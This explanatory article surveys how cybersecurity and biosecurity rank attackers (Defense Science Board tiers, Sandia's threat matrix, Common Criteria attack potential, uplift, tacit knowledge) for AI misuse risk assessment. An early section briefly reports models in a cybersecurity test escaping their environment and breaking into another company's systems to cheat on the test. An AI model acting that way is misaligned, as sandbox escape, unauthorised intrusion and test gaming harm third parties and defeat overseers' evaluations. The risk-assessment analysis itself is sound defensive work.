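# Adversary Tiers from Biosecurity and Cybersecurity in AI Risk Assessment

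## What is an adversary tier, and why does AI risk assessment need one?

An adversary tier is a level in a ranking of possible attackers by capability. Security practitioners use tiers to decide which attackers a defence must withstand. AI developers and governments have borrowed the idea to estimate which attackers an AI system might help to cause serious harm, and how much it might help them. Much of this work concerns cyberattacks and biological weapons. Cybersecurity and biosecurity each had their own ways of classifying attackers long before AI became a concern.

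An AI system that writes working software and explains laboratory procedures well would help four kinds of user in different ways. A novice with a general education and no practical experience can learn in an afternoon what might otherwise take months to find, but will still have no laboratory and no practice working in one. A trained scientist or professional hacker already knows most of what the system would tell the novice, and values it for quick help with a hard problem. An organised group with money and staff may need it only to fill in for one missing specialist. A state programme has the specialists too, so it gains mainly where the system is faster or better than they are. Calling the system dangerous therefore involves four separate claims, one about each user, and some may be true while others are false.

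In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Carter Musheno pictures the difference as a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs of the ladder are the expertise, money, equipment, materials and contacts the actor can use to reach it. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones. A higher gate means the attack is more difficult, not necessarily more harmful. The picture is a little too simple, because it implies that an actor's shortages come in a fixed order. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges, but more explanation won't make up for the missing equipment.

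The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise states in its public draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), that misuse risk depends partly on the motives, resources and constraints of malicious actors. Serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them.

### Threat models, tiers and profiles

Threat modelling means setting out who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how harm would follow. The *threat modeling* entry in NIST's online glossary covers the defender's side as well as the attacker's. A threat actor, or adversary, is any person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm. In its draft, NIST asks AI developers to write a "threat profile" for each danger they foresee, stating the malicious task, the actor, how that actor would use the model and how harm would result.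 One capability can call for several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a state would both find software that detects security flaws automatically useful, but they would use it differently.

These definitions assume that attackers are people or organisations, so they have no obvious place for an AI model that is itself the attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

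A tier combines several attributes of an adversary into one level. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines a "cybersecurity apprentice" as having one to three years of professional experience, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. Its "cybersecurity practitioner" has three to ten years of experience, a technical speciality and the same budget limit, so the two tiers differ mostly in skill. In other tier systems, a higher level may also mean more money, people and time, and a reader who sees only the level cannot tell which of these matters.

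An attribute profile rates an actor's attributes separately instead of combining them into one level. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes rating each actor on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. A ladder has to place a rich group with no scientists above or below a gifted scientist with no money, while a profile records that they lack different things. The drawback is that profiles multiply quickly. Even with only three levels per attribute, there are 729 possible actors, far more than anyone will test a model against.

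Every test involves a choice of actor, though, whether or not the testers state it. Zhang gives the example that evaluators often let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt works. Whether to allow five attempts or a hundred depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has, so a team that has not imagined an attacker has no grounds for choosing.

### Who they are, what they can do, what they have done

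Analysts sort attackers in three ways, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them.

The most familiar way to classify adversaries is by identity, such as criminal, terrorist or state. Identity indicates something about motive but very little about ability. "Terrorist" covers a lone amateur as well as a funded organisation with a doctoral scientist on its staff. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, its 2012 manual for US federal agencies, treats the type of adversary as merely a name. Assessors use the type to identify which characteristics to look at, and can assess only those characteristics. Zhang found that some AI companies' safety policies nevertheless use "terrorists" as a description of the actor.

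Tiers rank adversaries by capability. The scheme that AI developers cite most directly comes from RAND, a US research organisation, and has five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the priority operations of the most capable states.

The third way uses observed behaviour. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. MITRE ATT&CK is a catalogue of tactics compiled from real incidents. Both help a defender interrupt an attack or reconstruct one afterwards. Zhang objects that such frameworks describe past attacks, whereas a developer about to release a model has to reason about people who have not yet acted. That is fair, but a record of past attacks is still one of the better ways to specify a capability tier because, as NIST points out, the methods an attacker uses are evidence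 of what the attacker can do.

### Capability is only part of the threat

A high tier does not mean a high risk. When NIST assesses how likely an attack is, it considers the adversary's capability, intent and targeting (the choice of whom to attack). Many analysts replace targeting with opportunity, a broader term that includes access to the target and to the materials the attack requires. NIST then separates the chance that an adversary starts an attack from the chance that the attack, once started, does damage. Capability mostly affects the chance of damage.

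The history of biological weapons shows that capability and intent do not always go together. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, recalls that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq had such weapons but never used them, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had the intent that those states lacked. Its biological programme failed even though its lead scientist held a doctorate in virology and had access to written protocols, so a scheme that ranked adversaries by qualifications alone would have placed the cult too high.

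AI may also change intent, which makes intent and capability harder to separate. Sandbrink suggests that if AI assistants make laboratory work seem more achievable, more groups may try it, and one of them may succeed. He adds that weapons with more predictable effects could appeal to states that now see little use for them. A test of what a single user can do with a model would not measure either effect. Under the NIST draft, developers should accordingly consider malicious actors' willingness and possible number as well as their capacity.

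### Uplift, and the baseline it needs

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than the same actor could achieve with the other tools available. What the actor could achieve with those other tools is the baseline. A test that reports only how well people did with the AI doesn't measure uplift, because it gives no baseline for comparison.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model changes the chance of completing some harmful task as follows.

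| Actor | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 5% | 5.0 | 4 percentage points |
| Expert | 60% | 70% | 1.17 | 10 percentage points |

The novice gains far more by ratio, while the expert gains more by percentage points. Both calculations are correct, so an author who reports only one is choosing which actor looks more worrying. Estimating harm from either figure also requires knowing how many novices and experts make the attempt. If a hundred of each try, the model adds four successes among the novices and ten among the experts. If a thousand novices and twenty experts try, it adds forty among the novices and two among the experts. Harm also depends on how much damage each success does, which may be greater for an expert.

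Published studies measure uplift in different ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines it as the average estimated risk with AI divided by the average baseline risk. Experiments often report odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean that about 34% of the group with the model did; if 50% had, about 82%. The figure covers only writing a protocol, not carrying it out.

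The baseline is open to dispute. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses an attacker who makes little or no use of AI. Under the NIST draft, developers instead count the tools that actors already have, including existing AI models, and call what the new model adds its marginal risk. The first baseline suits measuring how AI as a whole has changed the threat, and the second suits a decision about one release. A developer who uses only the second can miss a large cumulative increase. If three successive models raise the invented novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, then to 3.5%, then to 5%, together they multiply the risk by five, although no single release more than doubles it.

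Goemans and colleagues define uplift by tiers instead. An AI system provides uplift if it lets an actor perform as well as someone from a higher tier, for example if a technical non-expert can find and exploit software flaws as effectively as an apprentice. This definition gives evaluators something definite to test, but it ignores any gain that falls short of the next tier. They concede that a fuller account would have to cover attacks that become larger or more frequent while the attacker's skill stays the same. Some other standards in use are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's policy for promising to detect "material uplift" in controlled trials without defining how much uplift is material.

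### More people at the old level, or a new level

Helping the novice in the table gives one more person an ability that others already have, but the best experts may use help to do something nobody could do before.

Sandbrink drew this distinction in 2023 by separating two kinds of AI. Large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, would mainly widen access to existing knowledge and skills. Biological design tools, systems trained on biological data to design proteins or other biological agents, would mainly raise the ceiling, meaning the worst harm that the most sophisticated actors could cause. Without either kind of AI, only a small number of actors can do large-scale harm, but the two together could put the higher ceiling within reach of many more people. He called these risks largely speculative at the time. OpenAI's 2024 testing used a category close to Sandbrink's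 idea of wider access. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports this category as "increased access", meaning that malicious actors gain more access to information and expertise on known biological threats.

The distinction between the two effects has held up better than the idea that each kind of tool produces only one of them. Sandbrink expected language models to make design tools easier to operate, and thought that language models trained further on biological data might become the most powerful design tools. CSIS reports that by August 2026, researchers had used language models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 designs they tested were viable. The work required expert researchers and extensive laboratory screening, so for now it is an example of AI helping people who are already among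 the most capable. The division by tool hardly applies in cybersecurity, because one general-purpose model can stand in for a skilled attacker and also search for flaws faster than a team of experts.

There is little evidence that the weakest actors always gain most from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* finds the largest uplift from the AI of late 2025 in a phishing scenario with RAND's lowest class of attacker. Beyond that, it finds no clear, strong link between an attacker's level and the uplift. These results are modelled estimates, so they are evidence against such a pattern but don't settle the question.

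Tiers record wider access better than they record a raised ceiling. Wider access moves actors from a lower tier to a higher one, but actors in the top tier have no higher tier to move into, so an evaluator who looks only for jumps between tiers will miss a raised ceiling.

### Two fields with different evidence

Cyberattacks happen constantly and leave records. Goemans and colleagues think conventional attacks are understood well enough from experience that a developer can list the main routes to harm and test a model on each. They make an exception for wholly new kinds of attack. The attacker's work is also entirely digital, so an AI system can do much of it directly.

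Biological attacks are too rare to provide a comparable record of what each class of attacker can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that controlled studies of human uplift have been most common for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because researchers lack reliable estimates of how often such events occur. A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and laboratory work that text cannot supply, so a biological tier has to describe what an actor can obtain and do by hand. The historical evidence for these descriptions is limited to a handful of cases, most of them failures.

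## How do cybersecurity practitioners rank attackers?

Cyberattacks leave enough evidence for practitioners to sort attackers by what they can do, and several organisations have published schemes for doing so. These differ because their users want different things. A military planner wants to know which attackers a network can realistically keep out. An intelligence agency wants to warn a power company about a hostile group without revealing how it knows about them. A testing laboratory wants to know whether a payment terminal is secure enough to certify. Most schemes describe what a given attacker can do, but laboratories certify products using the attack potential method, in which they start from an attack and work out what sort of attacker could carry it out.

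### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, ranks attackers in six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). The ranking depends mainly on what attackers do with vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or hardware that let them in. Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit known vulnerabilities, those in Tiers III and IV can find new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI can create them in products that were otherwise well protected, for example by tampering with a chip before the customer receives it.

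| Tier | Who belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | People who run malicious code that others wrote, often to show off | Phishing emails from an unknown sender |
| II | More experienced people who write their own tools for publicly known flaws | Phishing emails that appear to come from someone the victim knows |
| III | Skilled attackers who use previously unknown malicious code, often to steal data and sell it | None given |
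| IV | Large, well-funded professional teams, criminal or state, that discover new flaws | Flame, a complex virus exposed in 2012 |
| V | States that tamper with products during design, manufacture or delivery | Altered hardware that lies dormant until needed |
| VI | States that combine hacking with spies, bribery and physical access, in many operations at once | The Soviet typewriter operation described below |

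The Board gives rough costs for operating at different tiers. Tiers V and VI take billions of dollars and years of work, which in 2013 limited them to a few countries such as the United States, China and Russia. Attackers in Tiers III and IV are better funded than those below them, and Tier IV differs from Tier III mainly in the size and organisation of the team. The lowest tiers take very little money, as the Board reports that ready-made attack kits sold for between $40 and $4,000 and that almost anyone could use one against a known flaw that the owner had not fixed.

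The typewriter case shows what it means to create a flaw. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen IBM electric typewriters that the Soviets had modified ended up in the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. A replacement part that looked identical to the original transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans learned of it only through a tip from an allied intelligence service. Even then, about 25 engineers working six days a week needed X-rays and several months to recover the machines and find the device. The typists could not have protected themselves by being careful, because the typewriters were compromised before they reached the desk.

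Sorting attackers by what they do with flaws helps a defender decide what to buy. The Board thinks well-executed defences can stop Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, an organisation must also plan to limit the damage from successful attacks, because fixing known flaws is not enough. The Board considers complete defence against Tiers V and VI impossible and relies partly on deterrence, meaning the threat of retaliation. It also recommends protecting a small part of the armed forces to the highest standard, perhaps 20 aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds, because protecting everything would be unaffordable.

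The line between Tier II and Tier III is less clear than the table suggests. The Board's summary groups Tier II with attackers who use known flaws. A later passage divides attackers partly by whether they depend on other people's code. Tier II attackers write their own, so this division would group them with attackers who discover flaws. The difference matters if an AI model can write a working attack for a published flaw but cannot find a new one. Such a model moves its user from Tier I to Tier II, which is a minor step under the summary's grouping but a change of class under the later one.

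A single attack is also weak evidence of the attacker's tier. States with the most advanced methods usually try the simplest ones first, both to save money and to hide among ordinary attacks, so a phishing email may come from a teenager or from a Tier VI state. At best, an attack shows the minimum the attacker can do. Even that inference is unreliable because, as the Board notes, states sometimes pass advanced tools to groups that work for them, and low-tier attackers pick up sophisticated tools that others have exposed.

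### Sandia's threat matrix

Six years earlier, *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) had addressed a different problem, which was how the US government could tell companies about dangerous groups when much of what it knew was secret. The paper came out of work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, on protecting power grids and similar infrastructure. It proposed eight generic profiles. An analyst with access to secrets would match a known group to a profile and pass on only the profile's number. A power company could then work out which attacks someone with that profile could attempt and spend its security budget accordingly.

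Each profile rates seven attributes, three of which describe commitment. Intensity is how much the attacker will risk, up to imprisonment or death. Stealth is the ability to keep plans and membership secret. Time is how long the attacker can spend preparing. The other four describe resources: the number of technical staff, knowledge of computer systems, knowledge of physical systems (called "kinetic"), and access, meaning the ability to get someone inside a restricted system. In the table, H, M and L stand for high, medium and low, and "tens of tens" means several small teams with limited contact between them.

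| Level | Technical staff | Cyber knowledge | Kinetic knowledge | Access | Time | Intensity | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hundreds | H | H | H | Years to decades | H | H |
| 2 | Tens of tens | M | H | M | Years to decades | H | H |
| 3 | Tens of tens | H | M | M | Months to years | H | H |
| 4 | Tens | H | M | M | Weeks to months | M | H |
| 5 | Tens | M | M | M | Weeks to months | H | M |
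| 6 | Ones | M | M | L | Weeks to months | M | M |
| 7 | Tens | L | L | L | Months to years | M | M |
| 8 | Ones | L | L | L | Days to weeks | L | L |

Level 1 is the most dangerous, so the numbers run in the opposite direction to the Defense Science Board's. A more dangerous level doesn't always rank higher on every attribute. Level 3 attackers know more about computers than Level 2 attackers, and Level 7 attackers have more staff and time than Level 6 attackers but less knowledge. Ranking Level 6 as more dangerous than Level 7 therefore reflects a judgement that knowledge matters more than staff and time. That is reasonable for many attacks, but a company mainly worried about a long campaign of physical vandalism might reverse the order. Duggan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis behind the matrix rests on professional judgement rather than quantitative data.

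Seven attributes with three or four possible ratings each allow 3,888 combinations, of which the matrix keeps eight. An analyst assigns a real group to the profile it most resembles. If similarity means the number of matching attributes, a group can be equally close to two profiles, although Duggan and colleagues thought they had prevented this by making neighbouring levels differ on at least three attributes. One example is a lone attacker of medium intensity and stealth who will spend weeks to months on an attack, knows little and has no inside access. This person matches Level 6 on five of the seven attributes (all but the two kinds of knowledge) and Level 7 on five (all but time and staff). People worry about this kind of attacker when they imagine an AI system helping amateurs.

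Money does not affect an attacker's level. Duggan and colleagues treat it as a "multiplier" that can strengthen other attributes but is hard to translate into ability, partly because the value of currency changes. Money can even weaken an attacker, since a group that buys knowledge or access from outsiders becomes easier to detect. For a similar reason, the knowledge rating excludes skills that the group finds or buys elsewhere. Read strictly, this rule would exclude help from an AI assistant. The lone attacker in the previous paragraph would stay tied between Levels 6 and 7 even if an assistant supplied all the knowledge of a typical Level 6 attacker. The researchers did expect technology to raise skills throughout society, and they recommended revising the matrix periodically.

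The researchers' assumption that the seven attributes are independent of one another is harder to defend. They also stipulate that an attacker with only one or a few technical staff will not have high knowledge, because so small a group cannot run a research programme or share much information. This makes knowledge depend on staff numbers and excludes the lone expert by definition. Their rule that more staff necessarily means more knowledge is also hard to reconcile with independence, and their own Levels 6 and 7 contradict that rule.

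To check that real attackers fit the matrix, Duggan and colleagues used it to classify several past incidents. They assigned the 2007 attacks that disrupted Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries to one of the top three levels, assuming a single organisation was responsible. They warned that they would need to redo the analysis if many separate groups were responsible, and many of the attacks did come from ordinary computers after someone posted instructions online. They placed Joseph Konopka, an American who led a small group that sabotaged power substations, at Level 6. They put vandals who shot at two transmission towers in Oregon in 2004, knocking out a line for eight hours, near the bottom. In each case they inferred the attacker's abilities largely from the attack itself, so the cases show how to use the matrix but do little to test whether a level predicts what an attacker can achieve.

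### Shared scales and vocabularies

Sandia deliberately moved from naming types of attacker to ranking them by level. Sandia Corporation's *Red Team Metrics* (2008), a set of slides on testing systems by simulated attack, contrasts an older list of adversaries, such as "hackers" and "organized crime", with newer models built on threat levels. In *Cyber Threat Metrics* (2012), Mateski, Trevino and colleagues explain that labels such as "script kiddie", "cyber terrorist" and "nation state" carry preconceptions about motive and money, which make it harder to assess what the attacker can do. They adopted the matrix for a US Department of Homeland Security programme that assessed many civilian agencies each year and needed different analysts to reach comparable results.

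Mateski and colleagues also compare the matrix with Cyber Prep, a method from MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains ATT&CK. Cyber Prep has five levels, from unsophisticated to advanced, and rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately. An analyst can therefore use it to describe a highly capable adversary with little interest in attacking, or one with little ability that persistently pursues a single organisation. None of Sandia's eight profiles combines high and low ratings like this. Cyber Prep takes more work, however, because the analyst must consider more combinations instead of picking the nearest of eight profiles.

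The NIST *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* likewise rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately, each on a five-step scale from very low to very high. An adversary with very low capability has very limited resources, expertise and opportunities for a successful attack. One with very high capability has great expertise and ample resources, and can create its own opportunities for continuous, coordinated attacks. Because the scales are separate, an assessor can record that a capable adversary has no particular interest in the organisation. The scales are weaker as measurements, because the steps differ mainly in their adjectives. Two assessors who agree on all the facts about a group could still disagree over whether its expertise is "sophisticated" or "very sophisticated", since the guide sets no thresholds for budget or years of experience.

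STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a standard format that organisations use to exchange reports about attackers. Its vocabulary for sophistication has seven terms: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. The definitions of the upper terms closely follow the Defense Science Board's tiers. An "innovator" belongs to a well-funded team that discovers new flaws, and a "strategic" actor is a state that creates flaws by influencing how companies design or make their products. A separate vocabulary for resources has six terms: individual, club, contest, team, organization and government. These describe how attackers organise as much as what resources they have. For instance, a "contest" is a short-lived effort by people who may not know each other, and it need not have more money than a "club".

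The two vocabularies are separate, so a STIX report can describe an expert who works alone, a kind of attacker that Sandia's matrix excludes. Zhang objects that the fields are mainly labels for sharing intelligence and were not meant as a graded scale for setting up tests. The objection is sound for anyone who wants to turn "intermediate" into a time limit or a budget, but it matters less to an analyst searching a database for every known group that develops its own tools.

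### Why behavioural frameworks do not rank attackers

Three of the best-known cybersecurity frameworks, the Cyber Kill Chain, MITRE ATT&CK and the Diamond Model, do not rank attackers. The Diamond Model, which three security analysts published in 2013, describes each event in an intrusion by four connected features: the adversary, the adversary's capability, the infrastructure used and the victim. An investigator who knows one feature can use it to look for the others, for example by checking who else received emails from the same server, without deciding how able the adversary is. Zhang describes the model as a way of organising an investigation rather than a list of possible classes of actor. The other two frameworks also apply to attackers of any ability. A teenager and an intelligence service can pass through the same seven stages of the Kill Chain, and phishing has the same entry in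 ATT&CK whoever sends the email.

An attacker's behaviour can still be evidence for its ranking. Mateski and colleagues list questions for investigating an incident and match each one to the attributes in Sandia's matrix. If the attackers altered the system's logs to cover their tracks, that counts towards stealth and cyber knowledge. If antivirus products already recognised the malicious software on the day of the attack, the attackers probably needed less skill. The researchers also suggest noting which levels of attacker could manage each type of attack, so that one method might be open to Levels 2 to 8 and another only to Levels 1 to 3. The analyst would then start with an attack and work out who could carry it out, rather than starting with the attacker.

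### Attack potential: starting from the attack

Product certification uses a more exact version of this second approach. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, from smart cards to operating systems. An evaluator looks for ways to defeat the product, then scores how much each attack would require. The total for each attack is the attack potential an attacker would need to carry it out.

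The evaluator gives points for five factors and adds them up. The point values below come from the 2017 edition of the evaluation manual (version 3.1, revision 5). Anyone rating a real product should take the values from the later edition, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022).

| Factor | Points for each answer |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day 0; one week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
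| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none, attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the flaw, developing an attack method and carrying out the attack. A proficient person is familiar with the security features of that type of product, while an expert also understands the underlying technology and the techniques for attacking it. "Multiple experts" means that different steps require expertise in different fields. Knowledge of the product ranges from published manuals to design details that only a few of the developer's staff may see. The window of opportunity reflects how long the attacker needs access to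 the product, or how many samples the attack uses up. Specialised equipment is something an attacker could obtain without undue effort, while bespoke equipment is custom-built, tightly controlled or very expensive.

The total falls into one of five bands. The right-hand column assumes that the attack in question is the easiest one against the product.

| Total points | Attack potential required | The product resists attackers whose potential is |
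|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | Not even Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | High |

The following example is hypothetical, and its scores are invented. An attack on a device takes an expert two months and requires specialised equipment, brief access to the device, and design information that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose an AI assistant then allows a proficient person to do the same work in two weeks, and changes nothing else.

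| Factor | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| **Total** | **21: High** | **13: Enhanced-Basic** |

The required attack potential falls by two bands. The same device used to resist attackers of Moderate potential and now resists only those of Basic potential. If the assistant had saved time but the attack still needed an expert, the total would have been 16. If it had replaced the expert but saved no time, the total would have been 18. Both totals are in the Moderate band, so either change alone lowers the required potential by one band. Near a boundary, a small change in an estimate can also change the rating. If the proficient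 person had needed a month instead of two weeks, the score would have been 15 and the rating Moderate.

Other attacks would change much less. Suppose an attack takes a proficient person a week, but also requires sensitive design information, difficult access and bespoke equipment. It scores 1 + 3 + 7 + 10 + 7 = 28, which is Beyond High. Even if an assistant reduced the time and expertise scores to zero, the total would be 24, still in the High band. Time and expertise account for at most 27 of the 57 points that an attack can score, and the rest depend on information, access and equipment, which advice alone may not provide. The method therefore shows whether an attack depends on scarce skill or on scarce access or equipment, which a single tier does not.

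The numbers are only rough. The method helps evaluators compare attacks on products and make consistent certification decisions. It was never validated as a measure of what people can do with AI assistance, how many people could carry out an attack, or how likely anyone is to try. An evaluator would also have to decide how to classify the assistant. A chatbot that anyone can use would presumably count as standard equipment and add no points, but a model available only to vetted customers might count as specialised. The manual allows for some substitution between factors, since better equipment or more expertise can save time, but it has no guidance on how to score a tool that supplies expertise.

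Even within certification, the general method needs interpretation. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, draws on evaluation experience to interpret the method for one family of products, including payment terminals and smart meters. If experienced evaluators need separate guidance for a smart meter, scoring an AI-assisted attack on a whole company would require much more. For smart cards, the guidance also scores the discovery of an attack separately from its later use. This is useful because an expert may need months to find an attack that others could repeat in an afternoon.

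### Lapsus$ and the leaked state tools

The rankings are harder to apply to attackers who did unexpectedly well. Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included several teenagers, broke into large companies in 2021 and 2022, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, found in *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that the group relied largely on cheap, well-known techniques. The attackers bought stolen passwords, persuaded phone companies to transfer employees' numbers so that they could receive login codes sent by text message, and offered to pay insiders for access.

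These methods are Tier I or II on the Defense Science Board's scale, but the group used them to break into large companies. The Board had already reported that test teams regularly broke into US military networks using only Tier I and II methods, and caused so much disruption that organisers often had to restart the exercise without the attack. A low tier means that an attacker will use simple methods, but whether those methods work depends on the defences. In the Lapsus$ attacks, the weakness was often in a phone company or an outside contractor rather than in the victim's own software.

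A profile describes Lapsus$ better than a tier does. In Sandia's terms, the group had modest technical knowledge but unusually good access, because bribing or deceiving an employee counts as a way into a restricted system. In the matrix, only Level 1 has high access, and Level 1 also has hundreds of technical staff and decades to work. An analyst choosing the nearest level would put Lapsus$ near the bottom, and the rating would then omit the access that explains its success. The matrix describes the group's stealth better. Members boasted publicly about their break-ins, and British and Brazilian police made a series of arrests in 2022. The group could get into well-defended companies, but its inability to stay hidden for years is a large part of what separates it from a state intelligence service.

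Attack potential would have missed the group for a different reason. A laboratory that certifies a login device scores attacks on the device under stated assumptions about how people use it. If an attacker persuades a help desk to issue a new login, the device has not failed and its rating is still correct, but the rating does not cover that attack.

Leaks of state-built tools make ranking difficult in a different way, because they let attackers do more while their own skill hardly changes. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools that most experts believe came from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many owners had not installed it. Within weeks criminals were using EternalBlue to take over computers and mine cryptocurrency on them. In May it helped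 the WannaCry ransomware, which the US and British governments attributed to North Korea, spread around the world and disrupt British hospitals.

Finding the flaw and building a reliable tool to exploit it required an attacker in Tier IV or above, but a Tier I attacker could use the published tool against an unprotected computer. The leak removed most of the attack potential points for time and expertise in a single day. A method that scores each attack can record that change, but a ranking of attackers handles it less well. If the criminals remain in Tier I, the ranking understates what they can now do, but if they move up to Tier IV, it wrongly implies that they can find new flaws. The criminals' advantage also faded as owners installed the fix, whereas a team able to find new flaws could have replaced the tool.

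The leak also made tools weaker evidence of who was behind an attack. Before it, an investigator who found EternalBlue on a victim's network had good reason to suspect a state. Afterwards, investigators could infer almost nothing about who was using the tool from its sophistication, though it was still strong evidence of who had built it.

### Tiers as a guide to design

Defenders of the tiers can reasonably reply to both cases that nobody designed them to predict the outcome of a single attack. Duggan and colleagues wanted to help companies decide which protections to pay for first, and they acknowledge that a Level 8 attacker may achieve the same result as a Level 1 attacker through luck, good timing or an unprotected flaw. The Defense Science Board compares its minimum standards for networks to a building code. A building code specifies what load a roof must bear, and the collapse of a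 badly built roof in a light wind doesn't show that the code is wrong.

On this reading, the Lapsus$ case supports the tiers. An organisation that cannot keep out people with stolen passwords has no reason to spend money on detecting altered chips. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that companies with stronger login methods and several layers of defence resisted the group better. The Board's advice also applies to the leaked tools, since an owner who had promptly fixed a known flaw was safe from that attack.

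The reply is weaker at the top of the scale, where the design depends on a prediction about who will hold which capabilities. The Board expected deterrence to keep working only because the attackers in Tiers V and VI were a few states with much to lose, and because it was confident that the United States could identify whoever launched a catastrophic attack. It did not expect to deter terrorists or lone attackers, and relied on ordinary defences to stop them because their methods would be simpler. If a leak, a sale or a new technology gives advanced methods to people with little to lose, neither deterrence nor ordinary defences will work as planned.

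The reply also limits how AI developers can use these schemes. A statement that a model would let a "low-skilled actor" carry out a particular attack is a prediction about what someone in that tier can do. The cybersecurity rankings are a much better basis for deciding what to defend than for making that prediction.

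## How do biosecurity analysts classify those who might misuse biology?

Biosecurity analysts rank possible attackers mainly by their skills and how they work together, because biological attacks are too rare to sort attackers by the methods they have used. Analysts can also learn little from equipment, since, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, the materials and technology behind a weapon largely overlap with those of ordinary research.

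The ranking also reflects a view about why attacks have been so rare. According to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, the most common explanation for the absence of terrorist-made epidemics is that causing one is technically difficult, and that few people try partly for that reason. If the difficulty lies in skill, a classification should record who has it.

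### Skill that instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill gained through practice and mentoring that written instructions do not fully convey. The best-known example comes from the British sociologist Harry Collins, who in the 1970s studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone, and the groups that did succeed had all had personal contact with someone who had already built one.

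Collins later distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge, and the differences matter for AI. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down but hasn't, perhaps because it is secret or because the expert doesn't realise that a beginner needs it. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, like the ability to ride a bicycle, and comes only with practice. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or working in that group, as a driver picks up the unwritten habits of a city's traffic.

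Laboratory biology involves all three. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade historically learned almost by apprenticeship. He says that having a recipe does not mean someone can bake a soufflé. James Revill and Catherine Jefferson applied the idea to biological weapons in a 2014 paper. Righetti cites it for the point that published instructions may omit details or scatter them across several papers, which can leave a non-expert stuck.

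Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an American scholar of weapons programmes, developed the argument furthest in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She holds that people and teams carry the decisive knowledge, so a programme loses that knowledge if it loses its people or keeps them from talking to each other.

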